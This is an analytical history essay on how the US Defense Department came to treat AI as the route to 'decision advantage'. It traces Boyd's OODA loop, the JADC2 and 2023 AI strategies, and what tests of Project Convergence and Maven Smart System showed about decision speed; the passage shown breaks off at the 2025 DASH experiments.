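# How the US Defense Department came to treat AI as the key to "decision advantage"

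## Where the idea of decision advantage came from, up to 2021

In American military writing, decision advantage is the ability to make and carry out better decisions sooner than an opponent. Since 2022 the US Defense Department (which the current administration has called the Department of War since 2025) has argued in its strategies that AI will give American commanders this ability and, through it, an advantage in war.

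That argument combines several claims. AI might speed up a military staff's analysis and paperwork without making anyone's decisions better than the enemy's. And a commander might well decide faster and better than the enemy and still lose the war for lack of ammunition, allies or a sensible aim. Official texts often move from one of these claims to the next without distinguishing them.

The idea of decision advantage is much older than the department's interest in AI. A retired fighter pilot contributed the part about speed in the 1970s and 1980s. The phrase itself came from people who study intelligence, who meant something somewhat different by it.

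### Command and control, strategy and doctrine

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces, such as headquarters staff, radio networks, maps and rules about who may order a strike. Nearly all the proposals in this history are for improving C2.

The kind of document they appear in matters, though. In a *strategy* or a *vision*, leaders set out what the department intends. *Doctrine*, in the strict sense, means the joint publications on how forces fight. A vision does not by itself change how a headquarters works. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Visions* (2000) traced the genre to the corporate Total Quality Management movement of the 1980s, and remarked that the services' separate visions should in theory fit together but mostly just coexist.

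*Joint Vision 2020*, published in May 2000 by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, listed doctrine among the things the force still had to develop. Four years later, *Network-Centric Warfare*, a brochure from the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, still listed doctrine as unfinished work. An announcement of faster decisions in this kind of document is evidence of little more than intent.

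### Boyd's loop

John Boyd was a US Air Force colonel who taught air combat, helped to design the F-15 and F-16 fighters, and retired in 1975. He then spent about twelve years on a set of briefings that he never turned into a book. Air University Press eventually printed the 1987 version, slides and all, as Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). In it he describes a loop that anyone in a contest goes round, whether a lone pilot or a whole headquarters:

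1. *Observe.* Take in what is happening, through eyes, sensors and reports.
2. *Orient.* Make sense of it. Heritage, culture, past experience and the events themselves all shape the resulting picture.
3. *Decide.* Choose what to do.
4. *Act.* Do it. The action changes the situation, which both sides must now observe afresh.

The loop is usually called the OODA loop, after the initials of its steps, or the "decision cycle." Boyd held that it could describe command and control itself.

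Acting "inside" an opponent's loop is easiest to see in air combat. One pilot turns. The other sees the turn, works out what it means and starts a counter-move, but by then the first pilot has already done something else. The second pilot is responding to a situation that no longer exists, and he begins his next observation already behind and somewhat confused. After a few rounds he can no longer form a mental picture that matches what is happening, so he overreacts to some things and misses others. This is why Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its rivals. He then extended the idea beyond aircraft, to the German defeat of France in 1940 and an Israeli raid in 1976. These cases illustrate the idea but do not show how often the faster side wins.

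Boyd wrote that to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries," and many people take his idea to mean that whoever goes round the loop fastest wins. But he advised a force both to compress its own time and to stretch out its adversary's, by clouding what the adversary observes and getting in the way of what he does. A force can therefore gain on its opponent by deceiving him, without speeding up. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, a Marine Corps University article, likewise argues that even modest doubt slows an opponent's orientation and makes his decisions worse.

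Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. A force with a wrong picture of the battle gains little from moving through the loop quickly, because it makes its mistakes sooner. Boyd also warned that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative ends in chaos. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, explained that Boyd's idea of "rapidity" included knowing when to slow down.

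Boyd's views on technology are awkward for some of his later admirers. American command and control had failed in the evacuation of Saigon, in the attempted rescue of hostages in Iran in 1980 and in two large exercises. Boyd complained that the institutional response was more sensors, more computers and more satellites, "all tied into one giant, fully informed, fully capable C&C system." He thought this treated hardware as the solution, and he wanted to rely instead on people who had been through so much together that they could act on a commander's intent with few explicit orders. The system he objected to looks a lot like Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the department's later effort to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services.

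The armed forces took mostly the diagram from Boyd's work. Major Robert Polk, in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, found that most of the services put the four steps into their doctrine only to help describe command and control, while the Marine Corps adopted much more of the theory. Frans Osinga, in *Science, Strategy and War*, went back to Boyd's sources to show that the "fastest cycle wins" reading is incomplete.

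Other critics accept the OODA loop but doubt that it applies as widely as people assume. ML Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, called it a good idea that people apply "poorly and too liberally". He argued that tactical speed is one component of strategy, and that a commander who aims only for speed shuts out his other options. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* makes a milder complaint, that staff officers need to adapt Boyd's ideas before using them because they have to consider the global economy and a nation's capacity to sustain a long war, which few fighter pilots or infantry commanders of his day had to worry about. This seems right, and it bears on the claim that faster decisions win wars. Boyd's clearest cases are fights and raids, where a few minutes' lead can decide the outcome, whereas a war that lasts years gives the slower side time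 to recover.

### Networks and "decision superiority"

In the 1990s, computer networks became the hoped-for way to get inside the enemy's loop. Congress described network-centric warfare, in a law reproduced in the Defense Department's *Network Centric Warfare* (2001), as linking sensors, communications and weapons in one grid so that information flows freely to whoever needs it. In *Network-Centric Warfare*, the Office of Force Transformation argued that a networked force shares more information, which gives everyone a better and more similar picture of the battle. With that picture, it reasoned, units can coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders, and commanders can decide faster. The force therefore fights better and gets inside the adversary's decision cycle, a phrase taken directly from Boyd.

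The best evidence for the chain came from a US Air Force trial in the 1990s, in which pilots flew F-15C fighters with and without data links that let them share what their sensors saw. The fights ranged from one against one to eight against sixteen, by day and by night. The Defense Department reported that the kill ratio (enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost) rose 2.6-fold with the links. This large effect supports the claim that better-informed people can out-decide an opponent. But the setting was about as favorable as one could pick, with few players, short fights, and a shared picture made up mainly of aircraft positions.

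An army exercise in the same report is harder to interpret. Lieutenant Colonel Riera's battalion attacked up a valley while the opposing force pulled back, then moved around both its flanks to attack from behind. Riera managed to turn his battalion and fight in the other direction. He credited both his new command system and his soldiers' training, but nobody could say how much each had contributed.

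The Joint Chiefs had meanwhile named the goal "decision superiority," which *Joint Vision 2020* defined as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react." This is a demanding standard because it requires both good decisions and greater speed than the opponent. A headquarters that halves its planning time does not meet it if the plans are worse or if the enemy has also halved his planning time.

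Joint Vision 2020 promised "full spectrum dominance" but was cautious about decision superiority. It described information superiority (the ability to gather, process and pass on information while denying the enemy the same) as transitory and not an end in itself. It also warned that "decision superiority does not automatically result from information superiority", because a force also needed suitable organizations and doctrine, training, experience, and the right command and control tools. The Defense Department repeated the warning to Congress a year later and added that decision superiority covers the decisions of a whole fighting force, not only those of its commanders.

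The other warning concerned friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for whatever makes real war differ from war on paper. The Joint Chiefs listed its sources as danger, exertion, chance, the unpredictable actions of others, the frailties of machines and information, and "humans". American forces might manage to suffer less friction than the enemy, but its "fundamental sources" would remain, and information systems would add new ones. The Joint Chiefs put both warnings in the same few pages as the goal. At the time, Air & Space Forces Magazine repeated their point that superior information must first become superior knowledge.

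### "Decision advantage" as an intelligence term

The phrase "decision advantage" has a separate origin, possibly in the work of Jennifer Sims. She worked on the staff of the Senate's intelligence committee and then in the State Department's intelligence bureau, according to a Council on Foreign Relations biography, and later directed intelligence studies at Georgetown University. An endorsement of her 2022 book, *Decision Advantage*, credits her with originating the concept and its definition. Book endorsements are weak evidence of who coined a phrase, but a 2008 document links her to it more firmly. *Vision 2015*, the US intelligence community's plan for its own future, quotes her in a chapter on "Creating Decision Advantage".

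Sims had in mind a decision-maker stuck in a quandary. Good intelligence gives him an edge over his adversary, which resolves the quandary and lets him act. The passage that the intelligence community chose includes the sentence "This ability to lubricate choice is the real objective of intelligence." In the 2022 book, she distinguishes an intelligence advantage, or superior knowledge, from a decision advantage, or "having richer and clearer options than the adversary", as quoted by Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-2* (2025), a reader's blog. That definition does not include speed. Adam Svendsen (2023), reviewing the book in the *Journal of Strategic Security*, considered it a useful start on a theory that others could develop.

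Speed does appear in *Vision 2015*, as one technique among several. Secrecy may lead to decision advantage, and "so may speed, relevance, or collaboration." The historical cases in the chapter bear this out:

- Before the battle of Midway in 1942, American codebreakers told the navy what the Japanese fleet intended.
- In 1962, aerial photographs and analysis warned President Kennedy about Soviet missiles in Cuba and helped him to judge how Moscow might respond.
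- In 1967, analysts correctly forecast when the Six-Day War would start, how long it would last and who would win, which let President Johnson limit American involvement.

In each case the gain came from knowing something important in advance. In 1967 that knowledge helped a president do less. The intelligence community also cautioned that "such advantage will not be permanent or absolute."

By 2008, two terms that sound interchangeable were in use. The military's term, "decision superiority," included the idea of deciding faster than an opponent. The intelligence community used "decision advantage" mainly to mean better choices, whether by diplomats, police or generals. When the military later adopted "decision advantage," it used the phrase to include deciding faster than an opponent as well.

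### AI enters

Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved a classified version of the Defense Department's first AI strategy in June 2018, and the department released a public summary in February 2019, as FedScoop reported in *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In the summary, the department hoped that AI would improve the "speed of our operations", extract useful information from raw imagery, and generate options for commanders to explore. It listed these goals alongside predictive maintenance and simpler business processes, and the example highlighted in a box is software to predict when parts of aircraft and armored vehicles will fail. The summary does not focus on decision advantage, and neither that term nor "decision superiority" appears in it. The department also acknowledged that new technology in complex work brings "new forms of brittleness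 and error".

The department's chief information officer set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, according to the defense association AFCEA. The center was responsible for carrying out the strategy. Its staff were to find promising uses for AI, build prototypes with the military services and spread the ones that worked. This work concerned *adoption speed*, which is how fast the department buys, fields and updates AI. *Decision speed* is how fast a force completes its decision cycle in operations, and a military could easily improve one without the other.

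By 2020 a senior commander had explicitly linked machine learning to decision superiority. In *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy drew on his two years in charge of defending North America. He admitted that Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) was hard to describe and was perhaps best described by its ultimate purpose, decision superiority. He proposed finding authoritative data, putting it in a shared cloud and fusing it into one common picture. Machine learning would then spot anomalies, predict what would happen next and suggest responses. He compared the result to giving a rookie quarterback, in real time, the pattern recognition of a veteran with two decades of games.

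Advocates of network-centric warfare wanted to deliver information faster and left people to make sense of it. O'Shaughnessy went further. He thought machines could "replicate the knowledge and wisdom of a commander with three decades of experience", and improve on it. In Boyd's terms, AI was moving from observation into orientation. Software would now provide at least some of the experience and judgment that the Joint Chiefs had listed as separate requirements in 2000.

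O'Shaughnessy's main operational example was the COVID-19 response. At first his staff gathered reports by hand in spreadsheets and slides, and after hundreds of hours of work the results were too out of date to use. The process improved once medical units had phones, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center helped host the data, and staff had a predictive model. On April 14, 2020, the model predicted an outbreak around Stamford, Connecticut, and O'Shaughnessy sent medical teams ahead of it. Cases there rose from 412 on April 19 to 2,109 on April 22. This is decent evidence that better data tools speed up staff work, and one encouraging case of a good forecast. It is weak evidence of superiority over an opponent, because Boyd would have advised an enemy to study the model and feed it false data, which a virus does not do.

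It is uncertain who first linked "AI" to "decision advantage" in an official text. O'Shaughnessy used the older term in a signed journal article rather than an official one. By 2023, the department's AI strategy defined decision advantage.

The push for urgency came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, which delivered its final report in March 2021. In the chapter on warfare, its members expected AI to affect everything from strategic decisions to back-office support. They also expected it to reshape war's "speed, tempo, and scale", in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief. Future operations would rely on AI to help with targeting and commanders' decisions, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). The commissioners wanted an AI-ready force by 2025 and $8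 billion a year for AI research, up from about $1.5 billion.

In its *Final Report Executive Summary*, NSCAI warned that the American military could lose its technical edge within a decade unless it adopted AI faster. It added that even with the right foundations in place, American forces would be at a disadvantage on the battlefield without the right concepts and operations for using AI. The Joint Chiefs had attached nearly the same condition to better information in 2000.

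## How the 2022 and 2023 strategies tied the idea to AI

The Defense Department published three strategies related to decision advantage between March 2022 and November 2023. Two of them tie it to AI, but the National Defense Strategy, which outranks both, does not. Readers of the later documents could easily assume that it does.

### Sense, make sense, act

The Defense Department approved its JADC2 strategy in 2021 and released an unclassified version, the *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy*, in 2022. The foreword makes it a top priority to "regain and maintain information and decision advantage." "Regain" implies that American forces had lost at least some of that advantage, and the department's explanation was that adversaries had caught up in many of the capabilities and methods those forces relied on. The department presented JADC2 as an approach rather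 than a system. The services would keep their own programs, and JADC2 would push them to build command and control tools that work together.

The approach has three functions. In the first, *sense*, the force collects data from every friendly, hostile or neutral source it can reach and shares it through a "data fabric," a set of common interfaces that let one organization's software find and read another's data. The department did not mention AI in describing this function.

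AI's role is in *make sense*, where the force turns the data into an understanding of the situation and tries to predict what the enemy will do. The department expected AI and machine learning to "help accelerate the commander's decision cycle," as machines automatically extracted and processed data straight from the sensors. It wanted the resulting picture to be reliable, but the first benefit it named for AI was speed. It added that these advances would help forces operate when their command and control was degraded, but did not explain how.

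To *act* is to make a decision and pass it on. Here the department wrote about "the human elements of decision-making," supported by planning software and backup communications.

This is close to Boyd's loop, with "decide" and "act" merged. The Defense Department even promised that the force would "act inside an adversary's decision cycle." But it assigned AI to orientation, the step Boyd had most wanted to leave to experienced people.

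Faster analysis is of little use if an officer then waits an hour for permission to act. The department therefore expected AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities." It gave no example, but a commander might receive permission weeks ahead to jam a radar and strike its missile launcher as soon as the radar locks on to an American ship. A person still makes that decision, but does so earlier, knowing less about the circumstances.

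The department relied on *mission command* for times when the links fail. Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what they want to achieve and trust them to work out how. In keeping with Boyd's ideas, the department wanted commanders and staffs to train hard with their sensors and communications disabled and the enemy's intentions unclear. Mission command and pre-approved authority both let junior officers act without asking, but pre-approved authority works only if somebody has foreseen the event.

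The published summary has no numbers. The department wanted the commander's cycle to run faster than the adversary's, but did not publish an estimate of how long either cycle took.

### The National Defense Strategy and joint doctrine

The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), released on October 27, uses "decision advantage" once in its main text, in a list of qualities that the future force should have. A "resilient" force "maintains information and decision advantage" and keeps its communications and targeting working, but the entry does not mention AI. The official summaries collected in the department's *2022 NDS Fact Sheet* (2022) mention neither AI nor decision advantage.

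AI has fairly modest roles elsewhere in the strategy. The department planned to hire more specialists and to be a "fast-follower" in AI, adopting what commercial firms developed. It also promised reforms to bring its data, software and AI work together and "speed their delivery to the warfighter," which meant faster adoption rather than faster decisions. The strategy calls for faster and more accurate detection and targeting, and for surveillance and decision systems that survive interference and deception, but it does not present AI as the way to get them.

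The 2022 National Defense Strategy also treats AI as a source of danger. In a passage on how fast-moving technologies complicate escalation, it lists AI among those that could change combat and disrupt supply lines. The Defense Department thought the risk of accidental escalation was especially high in space and cyberspace, and it planned for crises in which American leaders would know less about what was happening and have trouble communicating. The Nuclear Posture Review, published in the same volume, promises to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also emphasizes giving the president enough time to gather information and deliberate.

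Later texts read the link between AI and decision advantage into the 2022 National Defense Strategy. The 2023 AI strategy cites that document on the need to deter China, which is a fair summary of it. The next sentence adds a new promise, that faster adoption of AI will bring "enduring decision advantage," which will help to strengthen deterrence.

Joint doctrine moved a little further in June 2022 with a new edition of *Joint Publication 3-0*, the main doctrine on campaigns and operations. A passage quoted in Price's *Decision Advantage and Initiative* (2024) calls for leaders to decide fast enough "to outpace adversaries" and describes "automation, preplanned responses, and mission command" as essential. These are nearly the same elements as in the JADC2 strategy, with automation in place of AI. Doctrine still leaves commanders some freedom, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications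 Operations Series* page describes it as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount.

Brian Price, who teaches at the Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, found that "decision advantage" had "stubbornly eluded" a department definition for years, even as the department kept using the term. The Air Force published its own definition in November 2021, describing decision advantage as a product of understanding the situation, exchanging information, and making and communicating decisions "by maintaining advantages in all domains." Price objected that such advantages may be impossible to achieve. The Army preferred "decision dominance," which General John Murray explained in 2021 as sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and assessing "faster and more effectively than any adversary."

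### The 2023 strategy and its definition

On November 2, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks presented a new AI strategy, which replaced the one from 2018. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had taken over the work of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had written it. The subtitle of the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is "Accelerating Decision Advantage," and it finally contains a definition. The department calls decision advantage a "competitive condition" and identifies it by five outcomes:

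- commanders know and understand what is going on in the battlespace
- the force can adapt how it plans and how it uses its units
- kill chains are quick, accurate and hard to disrupt
- supply, repair and other support keep working under pressure
- the department runs its business side efficiently

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

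The last item covers work, such as processing invoices, that has no direct part in defeating an enemy. The department argued that an advantage in combat also depends on "hundreds, or thousands, of decisions" made far from the front, including by program offices. That is true, and a force that orders the wrong spare parts will suffer for it. But the definition then covers almost anything the department does competently, so an office can report automating its travel claims as progress toward decision advantage.

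The bigger problem is that the definition describes a "competitive condition" without comparing the department with any opponent. *Joint Vision 2020* had required better decisions, carried out faster than an opponent could react. Under the 2023 wording, the department could improve on all five outcomes while China improved more, and the definition would not show that the department had fallen behind. The department's announcement, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), makes the first outcome a comparison by calling it "superior" battlespace awareness, but the strategy itself omits the word "superior". The department also put off choosing performance measures, promising that the CDAO and the rest of the department would agree on them later.

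Most of the strategy is about the groundwork. Its "AI Hierarchy of Needs" is a pyramid with good data at the bottom, analytics and metrics in the middle, and "Responsible AI" at the top. The middle layer consists of models and charts that help leaders understand their own area, and the top layer is AI developed and used under the department's ethical principles. Data governance supports the lower layers, testing supports the top one, and skilled staff surround the pyramid. Because of this order, an office that asks for an advanced decision-support model might first get a simple dashboard to help it see its current position and ask better questions. An appendix lists questions for judging data, including how often values match reality, how long after an event they become available, and whether anyone could have tampered with them.

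This is sensible advice, and it shows that the Defense Department had learned something since 2018. It is also almost entirely about adoption. The speed the strategy specifies is for deploying software, in "hours or days, not months or years." The department intended to manage the risks by releasing software continually and learning from use, rather than trying to foresee every problem. This works well for a budgeting tool, where users can report an error and get a fix the next day, but an error in a kill chain may kill people before anyone reports it.

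The 2023 strategy repeatedly promises that the advantage will be "enduring," yet it also predicts that competitors will field the same technologies. In 2008 the intelligence community had cautioned that decision advantage would be neither permanent nor absolute. At the launch, Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO, offered a way to reconcile these views. "What wins today might not win tomorrow," he said, so the strategy tried to build an organization that could keep producing new AI weapons and tools rather than pick a handful to beat adversaries. On this reading, any single tool gives a temporary lead, and the lasting advantage comes from replacing tools faster than adversaries do. The claim is coherent, but it depends on the department buying and updating software quickly, which few people would have considered one of its strengths.

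Hicks made the case for AI more directly. The Defense Department quoted her as saying that AI-enabled systems can speed up commanders' decisions and improve their quality and accuracy, which "can be decisive in deterring a fight and winning in a fight." Her three claims, about speed, quality and the outcome of wars, are each defensible as statements of what AI can do, but evidence for one does not establish the next. She also said that AI gives "even better decision advantage than we already have today," according to Inside Defense (2023). Only twenty months earlier, the JADC2 strategy had referred to regaining an advantage. The department may have regained it by then, but there was no agreed measure for checking whether it had.

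She also cautioned at the launch that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems," and wrote in her foreword that the department already used AI and analytics and had "learned crucial lessons about their limitations." She said data quality and network infrastructure needed more work. Wang reports in *Pentagon unveils AI strategy to boost US 'decision advantage' in China competition* that she also denied that the United States was seeking an AI arms race with China.

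### What a faster middle step buys

As a hypothetical example of what the JADC2 reasoning implies, suppose an American headquarters takes an hour to complete its cycle and AI makes the middle step ten times as fast.

| Step | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Make sense | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Act | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Whole cycle | 60 minutes | 33 minutes |

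The whole cycle is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the analysis instantly, the cycle would still take 30 minutes, because the other steps would take just as long. This explains much of the JADC2 strategy. Once the analysis takes three minutes, sensing and acting take up nearly all of the cycle, so the department has good reason to want better-connected sensors and permissions granted in advance.

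A modest gain may still be enough. Against an enemy who needs 45 minutes, the Americans used to finish 15 minutes later and now finish 12 minutes earlier, which could matter a lot in an air battle. But if the enemy's time is divided in the same proportions as theirs and he gets equally good software, his cycle falls to about 25 minutes and he is ahead again.

Mistakes are the other difficulty. A headquarters running continuously completes 24 cycles a day at the old speed and almost 44 at the new one. If one decision in twenty is wrong at both speeds, bad decisions rise from 1.2 a day to 2.2. Good decisions rise in the same proportion, so the faster speed may still be worthwhile, but some mistakes, such as hitting a hospital or an ally's ship, do damage that more good strikes cannot undo. To keep mistakes at 1.2 a day, the headquarters would have to cut its error rate almost in half.

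It could also spend 11 of the 27 minutes saved on checking the software's conclusions and still finish a minute before the enemy. Some of JADC2's developers had this in mind. An official working on it at US Northern Command, quoted by Price, said that the new tools would give people "more time and more options" to make a decision.

### Objections and replies

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) divided decision-making into parts and asked which ones AI can take over. AI is good at what they call prediction, filling in missing information from data, but it doesn't supply judgment, which means working out what one wants and how much each kind of mistake would matter. Software might estimate a 90% chance that a truck is carrying missiles, but it can't settle whether 90% is enough to justify a strike when the truck is parked beside a clinic. They argued that good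 data and human judgment become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, and they expected wars fought with AI to involve a lot of uncertainty and organizational friction rather than rapid robotic victories.

The department could reply that it never proposed to automate judgment, since the JADC2 strategy leaves "act" to people, assisted by software. Price describes how people and software might divide the work. His college teaches officers to draw up decision-support matrices, tables that set out in advance what information would trigger each decision and what risks each option carries. Staff now do this by hand, which is laborious, but he reports that it already makes decisions faster and better informed. Software could fill in the tables as reports arrive, so that people exercise their judgment beforehand, with time to think, and leave the prediction to machines. I think this is a good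 answer for decisions a staff can foresee. When the enemy does something not in the table, people have to think again at their usual speed, and the three minutes in the example might become thirty.

Speed may also make wars harder to contain. A commander who acts within minutes has less time to find out whether a missile launch was an accident or whether a silent satellite has broken down. If both sides expect the other to act quickly, each has a reason to go first. The National Defense Strategy lists unclear thresholds and poor visibility in a crisis among its concerns, which supports this objection. Northern Command's position is that faster analysis leaves more time for deliberation, but that depends on what commanders do with the minutes they save. Pre-approved authorities push them to act sooner, and an opponent cannot see that an American headquarters is using the extra time to double-check.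 The promise of human control over nuclear decisions helps with those decisions, but it does not cover the conventional strikes that might lead to them.

A force that depends on its networks also gives the enemy an obvious target. Price notes that Chinese "systems destruction warfare" aims to deny an opponent key information and paralyze it, while Russian planners try to inject ambiguity into an opponent's decisions. He faults descriptions of JADC2 for stressing speed and information while neglecting human factors, such as trust and education, that would help a force withstand these attacks. But he supports the project and thinks Boyd went too far in dismissing technology. He observes that few Americans would willingly go to war without radar aircraft such as the AWACS, even though a capable enemy might shoot them down.

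The strategies answer the threat to networks with backup communications, better cyber defenses and mission command. These are reasonable precautions against broken links, because a commander whose screen goes blank knows he has to manage without it. False data is more dangerous because the screen still works and the AI still produces its recommendation in three minutes, so nobody realizes it is time to fall back on mission command. The 2023 strategy raises the question of tampering, but that doesn't mean anyone could detect it in the middle of a battle.

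Price's most basic point is that a decision brings no advantage until someone acts on it. He would define decision advantage to include seizing or keeping the initiative, which means making the opponent react to events rather than shape them. Unlike the department's definition, his ties the idea to an opponent again. It still applies more to operations than to whole wars, and he concedes that even perfectly executed operations may fail under a flawed strategy, as they arguably did in Afghanistan. With faster decisions, the US would have carried out the same strategy there sooner.

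## The programs built to speed up decisions, and what tests and audits found, 2020 to 2025

The 2022 and 2023 strategies promised faster decisions but included no measurements of decision speed. The available measurements come from a few programs and experiments, some older than the strategies. These measurements are hard to compare because officials timed different things.

### What each program was for

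The Air Force's contribution to JADC2 was the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a data network to connect Air Force and Space Force sensors, aircraft and weapons. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, conceived it as a military "Internet of Things," according to Breaking Defense (2021). By 2022 the Air Force was working on two pieces of it. One was communications equipment for refueling tankers, to relay sensor data from F-35 fighters to command posts on the ground. The other was cloud software to combine air-defense data for the commanders who protect North America.

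The Army's Project Convergence was a series of demonstrations. In 2020 the Army tested its own technology, in 2021 the other services joined, and in 2022 the Army planned to include more than 250 technologies and several allies. The Navy's Project Overmatch was meant to give ships, aircraft and Marines a common network and software tools. The Navy keeps most of it classified, so it adds little to the public evidence.

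The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) involve the combatant commands, which direct American operations in a region or in a field such as space. About every three months, participants try new ways of combining live data on working networks. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Deputy Secretary Hicks told the CDAO to relaunch the series in 2022. In the summer of 2023, she gave the office until the end of the year to use the experiments to produce a first version of CJADC2. This was the new name for JADC2 after the department added "Combined" to include allies.

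### Twenty minutes to twenty seconds

The best-known speed claim comes from the first Project Convergence, held at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement. Satellites photographed the area and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where an AI system called Prometheus picked out targets. The targets appeared on a digital map, and a second program, FIRESTORM, compared terrain, threats and available weapons and recommended a cannon. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away.

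Army officials told C4ISRNET that such tools had cut the time between collecting sensor data and ordering a weapon to fire from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, although a poor network or extra relays could lengthen it. Before the demonstration, General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, had used 20 seconds in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* for a different interval, from when a satellite or drone detects a target to when the artillery opens fire. He contrasted this with the "tens of minutes" that once passed between identifying a target and hitting it, but that figure includes the shell's flight, unlike the 20 seconds. In the Yuma engagement, the shell was in the air for longer than the software and operators took to choose the weapon and send the order.

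The demonstration was also small, with two sensors, two shooters and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. Ashley Roque of the defense publisher Janes watched it and thought the Army seemed to have met its 20-second goal. But Roque's *Lessons learned* also describes several misfires, after which people at the site began to ask whether the network was a single point of failure. Prometheus was still improving its accuracy, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found, which presumably took more than 20 seconds. Yuma showed that software can greatly shorten the time from detection to order when the links work and there are few targets.

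### The first version of CJADC2

In February 2024, Hicks announced that the "minimum viable capability for CJADC2 is real and ready now" (Clark, 2024, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*). She called it fast and extremely reliable but, citing security, would not say what it did or where.

The CDAO's deputy head, Margaret Palmieri, had given slightly more detail a month earlier. She called it "largely a connection of existing capabilities," according to Breaking Defense, and said the 2023 experiments had concentrated on long-range strikes at sea in the Indo-Pacific. In the seventh GIDE, participants sent targeting data digitally from a combatant command down to the unit that would fire, to test whether the data would arrive and whether it was good enough to shoot with. They repeated the test with more weapons in the eighth.

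Sending live data all the way to the shooter is a tougher test than a simulation. But neither official published a time for the new process or the old one, so outsiders cannot tell how much faster the new one was. The department also had trouble putting it to use. Congress had not yet passed the 2024 budget, and Hicks said one commander considered the advances he was relying on "dead in the water" without it.

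### Maven Smart System and the 20-to-2,000 comparison

The department began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and other intelligence sat in systems that could not exchange data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, later estimated that people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Maven Smart System, the project's AI decision-support system, puts the data and the tools for acting on it on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research institute, explains how it works:

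1. The software takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models look for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
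4. Once the chain of command approves, the user sends the order from the same screen and watches the sensor feeds to see what happened.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, first tried the system in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on it, said the test showed "the art of the possible." Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the test "did not go especially well."

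The corps continued this work in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Every 90 days, developers changed the software and soldiers tested it, first in simulations and eventually with live fire. When soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. The corps's commander, General Erik Kurilla, judged the team by how efficiently it handled targets, not by whether it met development milestones.

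*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps showed it could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20. The later CSET study dates the achievement to 2022.

This is strong evidence that Maven reduces the number of staff needed. Even if the true reduction were only from 400 people to 20, it would be impressive. It is less clear how much of the reduction came from AI, because satellites, networks and ordinary software also improved over those two decades. The conditions differed too, since the older cell was working in a war and the corps built and tested its system largely in exercises. Probasco interviewed many of the people involved and watched one exercise, but she left out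 operational details because the system was in use, so readers cannot check how she measured performance.

The corps's cell matched the earlier one, which on its face means it got equally good results with far fewer people. The comparison does not show that the corps chose better targets or that either cell decided faster than its enemy.

Other figures for Maven and related tools also measure quantity. Central Command told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that tools from a GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours, but it did not give the starting number. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reports that members of the XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during a real operation, and that officials believed advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. None of these figures includes an error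 rate. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous. This is plausible if analysts spend the time they save on analysis, but CSIS does not cite error rates either.

Army leaders also want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty of time to dismiss an empty field, but it is very little time to decide whether to hit a building that may have civilians inside.

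### AI plans against human plans

In 2025, the Air Force came closer to measuring the quality of decisions with three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first took place in April. In the second and third, held in Las Vegas, six companies and an Air Force team built planning tools, and the organizers compared the results with those of military crews working without AI.

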